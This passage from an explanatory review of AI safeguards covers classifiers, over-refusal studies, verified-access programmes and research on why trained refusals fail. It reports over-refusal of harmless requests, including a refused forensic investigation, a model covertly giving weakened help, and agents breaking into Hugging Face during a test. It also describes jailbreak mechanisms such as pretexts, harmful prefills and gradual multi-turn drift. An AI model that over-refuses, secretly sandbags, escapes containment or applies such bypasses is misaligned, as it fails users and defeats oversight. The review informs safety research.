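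Self-assessment worked much less well as a live filter, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts failed and adjust. Used silently, it has found misuse that Anthropic's other tools missed. In one case, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US clearinghouse for such cases.

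O’Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that if a jailbreak has convinced a model that a request is acceptable, the same model may repeat the mistake when it reviews the conversation. A small external filter is less able to understand the conversation, but the jailbreak hasn't already misled it. The misuse that Anthropic found is evidence that the model can sometimes recognise harm after helping with it, but the published detection rates don't show how often it does so after a successful jailbreak. O’Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check, and that seems right.

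### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. The safeguards differ by stage. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes (isolated computing environments). When its staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, the safeguards have to protect against misuse by customers and misaligned behaviour by the model.

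For customers, the result resembles Anthropic's system. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. OpenAI had already said in a 2025 statement, quoted by SC Media, that it might block an unsafe output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement.

The main difference is that OpenAI's account starts before a model is released, while Anthropic's descriptions of Fable's classifiers deal with people who want to misuse a finished product. OpenAI wrote its account after the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The incident showed that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Filters on customers' requests would do little about damage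 a model causes before release. OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

### Why the layers must fail for different reasons

Sharma and colleagues compare their system to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each layer of protection misses some attacks, but an attack gets through only if every layer misses it. Whether the layers share the same weaknesses matters more than the number of layers.

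In the invented example, 49 harmful conversations get past the probe and classifier. Suppose the model's own safety training makes it refuse 90% of harmful requests. If the filters and the model fail for unrelated reasons, about five of the 49 conversations produce a harmful answer. If whatever got past the classifier also works on the model, all 49 do. This is quite possible, because a convincing story about a university course could work on both, and the same company may have trained both from similar rules.

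Cunningham and colleagues have some direct evidence on this for two of the layers, the probe and the external classifier. On jailbreak attempts, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, although the second pair used more compute. The probe was trained on similar data, so the difference probably arises because it uses the main model's activations, while an external classifier has only the text. The team chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data it used for the comparison, which may slightly inflate the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

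By the same reasoning, a system prompt is a less independent safeguard than its results suggest, because it relies on the model whose refusals it is meant to strengthen. Self-assessment has the same problem, though somewhat less so, because an attacker gets no feedback. Fallback, by contrast, diverts a request flagged by the classifier to a model that may lack the ability to do the task, which clever wording can't supply. Account enforcement depends on a person's behaviour over time, so disguising one request successfully doesn't defeat it, but using many accounts might.

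A layer can also fail because it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap in the system Anthropic's contractors used. The biology classifiers never checked the traffic, so no jailbreak was necessary. Because the transcripts had been stored, Anthropic could later run Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent in the affected period. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises, and found a few potentially dual-use conversations but no clear misuse.

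## The cost of blocking harmless requests

Every safeguard described so far also declines or blocks some harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example from Llama 2. When asked how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, the model declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process". This refusal came from the model's training. In current products, the filters around the model often cause more over-refusal than the training does.

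### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied how over-refusal develops during training. They repeated the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues on three small models, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. As training went on, the models refused both more harmful requests and more harmless requests that resembled them. The two larger models eventually handled more than 90% of harmful requests safely, but refused over 20% of these harmless requests. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question also rose temporarily to about 10%.

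The cause is that all requests share the same weights. When a training step teaches the model to refuse request x, the probability of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K compares the two requests' gradients, which describe how the model's output would respond to a small change in each weight. If both outputs depend on the weights in similar ways, K is large, and learning to refuse one request makes the model more likely to refuse the other. This is useful up to a point, because a model can learn from a thousand examples to refuse harmful requests it has never seen. But Lu and colleagues found that K was also high between harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, and that ordinary safety fine-tuning did not lower it.

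Their remedy, contrastive refinement, is an extra step before the usual safety fine-tuning. The team took 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the latter from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. They then adjusted only the model's earlier layers so that its activations for the two groups moved apart. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless requests the model answered on another test, OR-Bench, followed by the share of harmful requests it handled safely.

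| Model | Safety fine-tuning only | Look-alikes added to the fine-tuning data | Contrastive refinement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

The more common remedy, adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the fine-tuning data, helped only one of the three models on this test. Contrastive refinement helped all three and reduced safety little or not at all. It made the two larger models' answers somewhat worse, though. Their answers were rated better than those of the ordinary fine-tuned versions in only about 46% of comparisons scored by a grading model, and Llama's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by two to six points. The team detected refusals by searching for typical refusal words, so a vague answer without those words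 would have counted as help.

### What a stock refusal teaches

The wording of the training answers matters as well. In the dataset that Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, examined, most refusals open with a stock phrase saying that the model can't help, then explain why. Kim and Kim trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the answers to the harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

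| Training answer to a harmful request | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Malicious instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock phrase | 60% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Dropping the stock phrase made the model far more useful and slightly less safe. Safety fell a little more for Mistral 7B, which went from following none of the malicious instructions to following 8% of them when its training answers gave reasons that named the act. The models trained on reasons alone resisted four sets of jailbreak-style requests about as well as those also trained on the stock phrase.

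A model can learn to produce a stock refusal phrase in response to a single alarming word, because the phrase is the same whatever the request. But to explain why counterfeiting is illegal, it has to identify that the request is about counterfeiting. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock phrase only to training answers to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of 50 harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. When they attached the phrase to other words instead, the model still answered at least 88% of the "shoot" questions. The result for "money" was less clear, because the model answered fewer of the harmless "money" questions whichever word they chose.

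Repetition alone causes some of the unnecessary refusals. When every reasons-only answer began with a polite thank-you that contained no hint of refusal, the model answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 71% without the thank-you.

### What the benchmarks measure

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that people wrote to look dangerous, along with a contrasting set of unsafe ones. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

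OR-Bench is much larger than XSTest, with about 80,000 harmless prompts, of which Lu and colleagues used 1,319. A language model wrote the prompts, starting from toxic words, and several other models checked that they were harmless. Each XSTest prompt counts for 0.4 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish between models that rarely refuse. OR-Bench can, but some of the prompts that models labelled harmless may be borderline.

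Al Hasan and Biswas ran both tests, and two others about demographic groups, on 21 open-weight models in an audit published in May 2026. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, safe help or unsafe help. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, which also has a set of harmful prompts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
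| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all the models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of unsafe answers (r = −0.03). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting how it handles harmful requests. That seems too strong, because the result depends on one extreme outlier, the Indian model Airavata. Without it, their published figures give a correlation of about −0.4, meaning that models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer unsafe answers. This is weak evidence with so few models, but it fits what Lu and colleagues saw within a single training run, where refusals of harmless and harmful requests rose together.

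The trade-off is not fixed, though. Qwen2.5 32B refused only 0.17% of the harmless prompts and gave no unsafe answers to the harmful ones. A developer whose model balances the two poorly can hope to improve both rates with better training.

The over-refusal figures are more reliable than the safety figures. When a second judge model from another developer labelled the same answers, the over-refusal rates based on the two judges' labels correlated at 0.99, but the unsafe-answer rates correlated at only 0.36. Their labels differed mostly on answers that gave partial help or included disclaimers.

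However, the audit's XSTest rates are probably too low. All of them are multiples of 1/450, and XSTest has 450 prompts, which suggests that the team divided by all the prompts instead of only the safe ones. If so, the published 4.2% for Llama 3 8B should be 7.6%. Even that is much lower than the 21% that Lu and colleagues measured after fine-tuning the same base model. Meta's finished model had far more training than theirs, so small experiments like this one are probably better evidence of why over-refusal happens than of how common it is in products.

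Over-refusal also affects some people more than others. On a test about demographic groups, Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. Training meant to protect a group can also block harmless messages from its members. In one case, a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B declined to respond because the answer might seem discriminatory.

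### The trained model and its filters

The audit covered only open-weight models and English prompts. For its own models, Anthropic measures over-refusal with sensitive but harmless requests in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% with the chat site's system prompt. Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.59%, respectively. Sonnet 5 had the highest rate among the recent models compared, at 1.54% on the chat site.

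These figures are for the trained model alone, without the classifiers used with it in production. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because a session can contain many requests and some of the triggers were correct. But because few users are attackers, most of the people blocked were probably harmless.

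An average also doesn't show which users are affected. Someone who uses Fable to edit marketing copy may never have a request blocked, while at launch a biology student would have had almost every question blocked.

### Biology: a deliberately broad filter

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported in June that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without routing the question to a weaker model. (A prion is a misfolded protein that can cause brain disease.) Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

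Anthropic had expected such complaints. It judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they could not find anywhere else, and it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably tell dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a better classifier would delay the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology, so it chose to release the model with nearly all biology blocked.

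The August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The revision let Fable answer far more everyday health and classroom questions and help doctors more with clinical work.

The 85% figure includes all fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. Some are intentional, because Anthropic still blocks dual-use research. The revision therefore mostly helped people with everyday questions. Professional biologists, who perhaps had the most to gain from a stronger model, benefited least. A better classifier can't fully solve their problem, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same answer.

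Starting with a broad filter was reasonable, provided that the developer then narrowed it, which took about two months in this case. Fallback also made the blocking less disruptive for users in the meantime.

### Security: when defenders meet the block

Delays can matter more in cybersecurity, because defenders often work while an attack is under way. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes the problem for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders. These teams increasingly rely on AI models rented from a few providers. When a model refuses to take apart malware because the request looks like an attack, an analyst has to do it by hand.

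One example is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, the model refused the forensic request. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed their response. Hugging Face could switch at short notice because its business is hosting open-weight models, but most organisations could not have done so.

Bianco, who writes for Cisco's threat research group Talos, also argues that the restrictions burden defenders more than attackers, who can choose a less restricted model. He thinks better reasoning once made the restrictions worth tolerating, but that open-weight models have closed most of that gap. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a replacement ready.

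The strength of this argument depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If a freely available model were as good at hacking as Fable's underlying network, Fable's filters would hinder defenders and protect almost nobody. But strong models can still differ greatly in hacking ability. On the Firefox test described earlier, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits almost twice as often as Opus 5, so blocking public access to it probably does deny attackers some capability. That does not help an analyst whose request the filter has blocked, so keeping a second model ready is sensible either way.

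In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its generally available models block most cyber work and that defenders need the most powerful tools. Because this work can help attackers as well as defenders, the company keeps the broad block for the public and offers vetted professionals less restricted access.

Anthropic has also made the public filter more precise. To test it, the company sampled cyber-related sessions from older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those about patching known flaws or responding to an incident. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

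### The dispute over silent safeguards

The blocks in biology and cybersecurity were visible to users, but Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that when Fable detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would give deliberately weakened help without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

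Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. The company argued that enforcing this through the model would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break the terms.

The backlash began within hours and included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing access to the best tools in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about researchers who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

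Some of these objections apply to any block on AI research, visible or not, but the secrecy caused a separate problem. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the question, complain or use another model, whereas someone who doesn't know an answer was weakened may build on it. Since nobody could tell which answers were affected, anyone working near the restricted subject had reason to distrust all of them, so the harm could extend well beyond 0.03% of traffic. The silent monitoring described earlier, by contrast, reviews a conversation without changing the answer.

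Anthropic reversed the decision the day after the launch and apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can target a narrower set of requests, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false alarms. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, as in biology and cybersecurity, and give software developers a reason for each refusal.

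Anthropic warned that making the restrictions visible might mean more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. But outsiders had no way to check the silent version's low false-alarm rate, because people can't report a mistake they don't know about. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions altogether.

### Verified access and its burdens

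Verified access is the main remedy for people like the hospital's security consultant, whose requests look just like a burglar's. The developer vets the person, then loosens the filters for their account.

Anthropic began offering this for cybersecurity in the spring of 2026 through two programmes. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program served other vetted security professionals. In October, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, so that a team can apply for the level of access its work requires. Every tier gives access to the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for biologists.

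Vetting users is probably the best available option for professionals whose ordinary work looks dangerous, but it shifts some of the burden onto them. They have to apply, show who they are and convince the company that their work is legitimate. A large security firm can do this easily. It is likely harder for a student, a volunteer who looks for flaws in free software, or a researcher without a well-known employer, even though their work may be just as useful.

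Applicants may also have to wait for a programme to open or to cover a new model. In June, Anthropic said it was rolling out trusted access to Mythos 5 for approved biologists, according to Silicon Canals. Two months later, it still described access for professional biology research as a gap it meant to close. The life sciences programme covered Mythos 5.1 when it came out on September 1, but security professionals in the Cyber Verification Program had to wait until October. An organisation that first applies during a break-in will probably get its answer too late.

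Data retention is a further burden. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use Mythos 5, Fable 5 or later models that are at least as capable. This applies to the public model too, so verification doesn't remove it. Stored conversations help a provider find misuse that its filters missed. But a security firm may have promised its clients not to store details of their unpatched flaws on anyone else's servers, and a drug company may not want data about an unpublished compound kept there either. Such companies may be better off with a less capable model that they can run on their own computers, even if Anthropic would approve their application.

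## Why trained refusals fail

A safety-trained model can still answer requests it should refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two general causes in *Jailbroken*. The aim of refusing harmful requests competes with the aims of being helpful and following instructions, and safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. Guided by these two ideas, they got past the refusals of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on all 32 requests drawn from the developers' own red teaming. They had no access to either model's weights or training data, so their evidence for the causes is indirect. Later studies examined the internals of open-weight models and added more specific explanations.

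### When helpfulness and refusal compete

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, instruction tuning for doing what the user asks, and safety training for declining some requests. These aims agree on most requests but conflict on harmful ones, where the outcome depends on which aim influences the response most strongly for a given wording. Some jailbreaks work by making a refusal look like a failure to follow ordinary instructions.

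Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. RLHF's KL penalty and the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning both pull the model back towards how it behaved with less safety training. They expected that scale alone would not remove the conflict, because a larger model trained on the same objective would still have it.

Developers have since adopted reward rules that weigh safety against helpfulness, as in Llama 2 and safe completion. These rules resolve the conflict between the two goals only for requests seen in training, and only as well as the judge can score the responses. Wei and colleagues thought a full solution might have to incorporate human values into training from pretraining onwards. Midtraining on documents about a policy is a step in that direction, but its effects have so far been fragile.

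### Inputs that safety training did not cover

A model learns many languages, formats and writing styles from its pretraining text. Its safety examples are far fewer and mostly resemble ordinary requests. The model may therefore be able to follow an instruction written in an unusual form, even though its safety examples included nothing similar.

Greater ability can widen this gap. Wei and colleagues found an unusual form of input that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow, so it gave no harmful help in response. GPT-4 could follow it, but its safeguards were weaker than for plain requests. Safety therefore does not automatically keep up with ability, though larger models need not become less safe, because developers can extend their safety training too.

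The team proposes "safety-capability parity" as a remedy, meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because a small filter cannot flag an input it cannot read. In Anthropic's later tests of self-assessment, the largest of four models detected far more misuse than the smallest, which supports this idea. Training on translated and rephrased examples also helps close the gap between safety and capability, as does deliberative alignment.

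### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Even on familiar requests, safety training may change little beyond the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the safety-trained version of a small Llama 2 model, and 96.1% of its answers began with one of two stock refusal phrases. A small Gemma model from Google began 96.7% of its answers with the same phrase.

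The team then tested the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training. They gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When the team began each answer with a refusal phrase, these rates fell to as low as 2.1% and 1.0%. The pretrained models could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its apparent effect by teaching a model to begin its answer with one.

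To find out whether it had, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and pretrained models at each position in a set of harmful answers:

d_k = KL(π_trained(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is a harmful request, y is a harmful answer to it, and y_<k is the part of that answer before token k. Both models receive the same text, and d_k is the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token.

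As an invented example, suppose that the pretrained model starts to comply 90% of the time and to refuse 10% of the time, while the trained model complies 1% of the time and refuses 99%. The divergence at the first token is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.90) ≈ 2.2

Now suppose that, 20 tokens into a harmful answer, the pretrained model has a 95% chance of continuing and the safety-trained model has a 94% chance. The divergence is only about 0.001, so the safety training has almost no effect at that point.

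In both real models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a newer Llama model, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 near the start to about 0.5. If anything moves the trained model past its usual refusal phrase, the model may continue much as the pretrained model would have.

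### Why training changes mainly the opening

Trained refusals fail partly because the examples used in supervised fine-tuning rarely show how to recover from a bad start. People who write example answers do not begin with dangerous instructions and then change their minds. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself writes, but Qi and colleagues point out that once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalize.

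Training on refusals also tends to affect the opening words most, because the upward push on the correct next token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If p is 0.05 for the first word of a refusal and 0.98 for a later word, the pushes are 0.95 and 0.02.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theorem covering both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They assumed that after enough tokens, the pretrained model becomes almost certain of each next token in a refusal, and proved that the training signal at those later positions must then be small. In two Llama models, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but only to around 0.5, because the same sentence can be worded in many ways. The theorem therefore assumes a more extreme version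 of the tendency seen in these models.

Bach and colleagues give a different but compatible explanation, that early tokens receive more of the training signal because they influence every later prediction. They also looked at which tokens the pretrained model still favoured more than the trained one did. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words rather than explicitly harmful ones, so a list of forbidden words would not address the problem.

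### Making refusals deeper

Qi and colleagues responded with what they call safety recovery examples. Each one contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The text reads oddly, because no person would write it, but it gives the model practice at stopping. The team further trained the Llama 2 chat model to minimise

α · E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

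The first term trains the model to give the refusal r after the first k tokens of the harmful answer h. In half of the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was between 1 and 100. The second term trains the model on harmless requests x′ and its own earlier answers y′ to preserve its helpfulness. The team set α to 0.2 and used only 256 harmful examples.

The original model continued 42% to 57% of answers that had already begun harmfully, depending on how much of the answer was in place. After the extra training, it continued 3% to 5%. Its rating on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped less against a type of attack that uses automatically optimised inputs, whose success rate on the same instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. This suggests that shallow alignment explains some jailbreaks better than others. The team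 tested the remedy on only one small model, which had already been through safety training.

Later methods also affect tokens further into the answer. Bach and colleagues first adjusted the trained model's output as it wrote, lowering the scores of tokens that the pretrained model favoured. On one test, this cut successful attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%, but it required running both models at once. They then built the same correction into training, which reduced attack success by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models.

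Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is not enough, because an answer can turn harmful at any point, even after a long, proper refusal. They propose searching for the points where the current model is most likely to continue harmfully and training it to recover from them. The first version of their method made models more robust to this failure and stayed competitive against several common attacks.

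A model may also continue a harmful answer even when its internal state shows signs of the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer. They were hard to detect from the words of the answer but easy to detect at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The proposed defence inserts that marker again partway through an answer and checks for the signs there, so it relies on information already present in the model.

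### The compact features behind a refusal

Refusal seems to depend on a small part of what happens inside a model. According to Zong and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues (2024) identified a single direction in the activation space of each model they studied that strongly influences refusal. Weakening this direction makes the model refuse less often, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) argue that several directions are involved. Wei and colleagues (2024) attributed safety behaviour to about 3% of a model's parameters.

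If a small set of features determines whether a model refuses, an input that shifts those features can change the outcome without affecting the model's understanding of the subject. This helps explain how a jailbreak can stop a refusal without making the model less competent. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) also reviews earlier research indicating that models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model can then represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

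Researchers disagree about where these features are. When Zong and colleagues copied weights between models, the feed-forward layers carried over at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. Copying more of the safety-trained layers sometimes reduced refusals, so the layers evidently interact. Other work that Nguyen and colleagues cite traces the safety of Llama models to about 50 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention layers. These studies used different models and methods, and the location may also depend on how the developer trained the model.

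### Three ways of teaching the same refusals

Nguyen and colleagues tested that possibility in September 2026. They trained three pretrained models, each with 8 or 9 billion weights, in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The second was SFT with added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reference model. Each cell below gives the share of 2,000 jailbreak-style requests that drew a harmful answer, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

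| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO resisted the jailbreak-style requests best but still refused about a third of the harmless prompts. With reasoning added, every model refused fewer harmless prompts than with plain SFT, and Gemma refused almost none, but resistance to the jailbreak-style requests barely improved. Reasoning helped much more on a separate set of 420 harmful prompts, where it reduced Llama's harmful answers from 34.3% to 6.7%. The same training can therefore work well on one group of inputs and badly on another, as the idea of gaps in generalisation predicts.

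Refusals also worked differently inside the network depending on the training method. In Llama, refusals trained with SFT relied heavily on one attention head, while those trained with the other two methods relied more on feed-forward layers. In both Llama and Qwen, training with reasoning spread the refusal signal gradually across the layers instead of concentrating it in the middle layers.

Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusals that did not depend on a few components, that did not weaken the model's other abilities, and that a developer could correct with small, targeted edits. No method achieved all three. When they pushed Llama's activations towards refusal, for example, its score on a short knowledge test fell to 4% or less under every method, while Gemma's scores stayed fairly stable. Safety and general knowledge apparently rely on some of the same mechanisms in Llama, which makes a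 simple repair risky.

The comparison has some weaknesses. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the team trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts instead of the other methods' 20,000, and the data may account for some of its advantage. When the team ran the same Gemma model twice, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered. The comparison also uses small models and omits the reinforcement learning that large developers use.

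### When reasoning does not reach the answer

Training a model to reason about safety helps only if the reasoning affects the answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) examined this in open-weight reasoning models. They trained a probe on 256 examples to estimate from a model's activations whether it was about to refuse, then applied the probe throughout the model's chain of thought.

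In several poorly protected models, the refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and levelled off about as high as in well-protected models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a pattern Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. The well-protected models they tested showed little or no drop, so reasoning alone does not cause it.

The team traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that work against refusal. Switching some of them off brought successful attacks below 10%, but the same heads may do useful work elsewhere, and a model can partly compensate for a missing component. The team therefore preferred a repair through training. It scored each example by how much of the refusal signal disappeared:

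misalignment = plateau score − final score

If the score drops from 0.9 during the reasoning to 0.2 just before the answer, the misalignment is 0.7. The team trained two models on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Harmful answers on one standard test fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the other. Training on all the examples reduced harmful answers slightly more, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered scores on a difficult knowledge test by 2.0 and 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.0 and 0.7 for the small set.

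These models apparently needed a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing, more than they needed new knowledge about harm. The repair requires access to a model's activations, so only the developer can apply it to a closed model. The probe learned from examples of refusals and ordinary answers, and a high score does not prove that a model has correctly understood why a request is dangerous.

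### What the text cannot reveal

Some failures would remain even if a model always acted on its own judgement, because it usually cannot check whether a user's stated purpose is true, as in the example of the hospital's security consultant and the burglar.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a dual-use question and 10 of them intend harm. All 10 attackers invent a professional reason for asking, and 297 of the 990 legitimate users give a real one. Attackers then account for 10 of the 307 messages that contain a reason, or 3.3%, compared with 1% of all the messages. In this example, a reassuring explanation is weak evidence of bad intent. But a model that ignored every explanation would fail the 297 people who told the truth.

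Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate, such as academic and historical pretexts for speaking as an extremist. Opus 5 had shown a similar weakness with fiction and roleplay. These failures appeared in only some of the reviewers' tests, and the chat site's system prompt reduced them.

### Judgements that weaken over a conversation

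Long conversations make intent harder to judge because the user can reveal it gradually or change the subject in small steps. The reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic says this needs improvement. In its simulated conversations about child safety, the model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 84% of them without a system prompt and in 100% with the chat site's prompt. For suicide and self-harm, the prompt raised the figure from 60% to 94%.

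In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) connect this problem with shallow alignment. As a conversation develops, a cooperative opening can become the most natural way to begin the next reply, even when the latest request is harmful. Because the opening steers the rest of the answer, their defence has the model write a short assessment of the user's underlying intent before each reply, along with a decision to comply or refuse. The model then writes its reply with that decision already in place.

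Reinforcement learning rewards only the last turn of each training conversation:

R = 1 if the decision matches the known type of conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise

The team built each conversation from a request that it already knew to be harmful or harmless, so it needed no judge model. Half of the conversations were harmless, to limit over-refusal. These are the results for two small models:

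| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, average of five multi-turn tests | 59.9% → 90.4% | 46.1% → 93.4% |
| Safe answers to attacks written by people | 38.0% → 58.5% | 22.3% → 75.2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 10.0% → 20.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% |
| Harmless XSB prompts refused | 30.0% → 54.4% | 15.6% → 56.8% |

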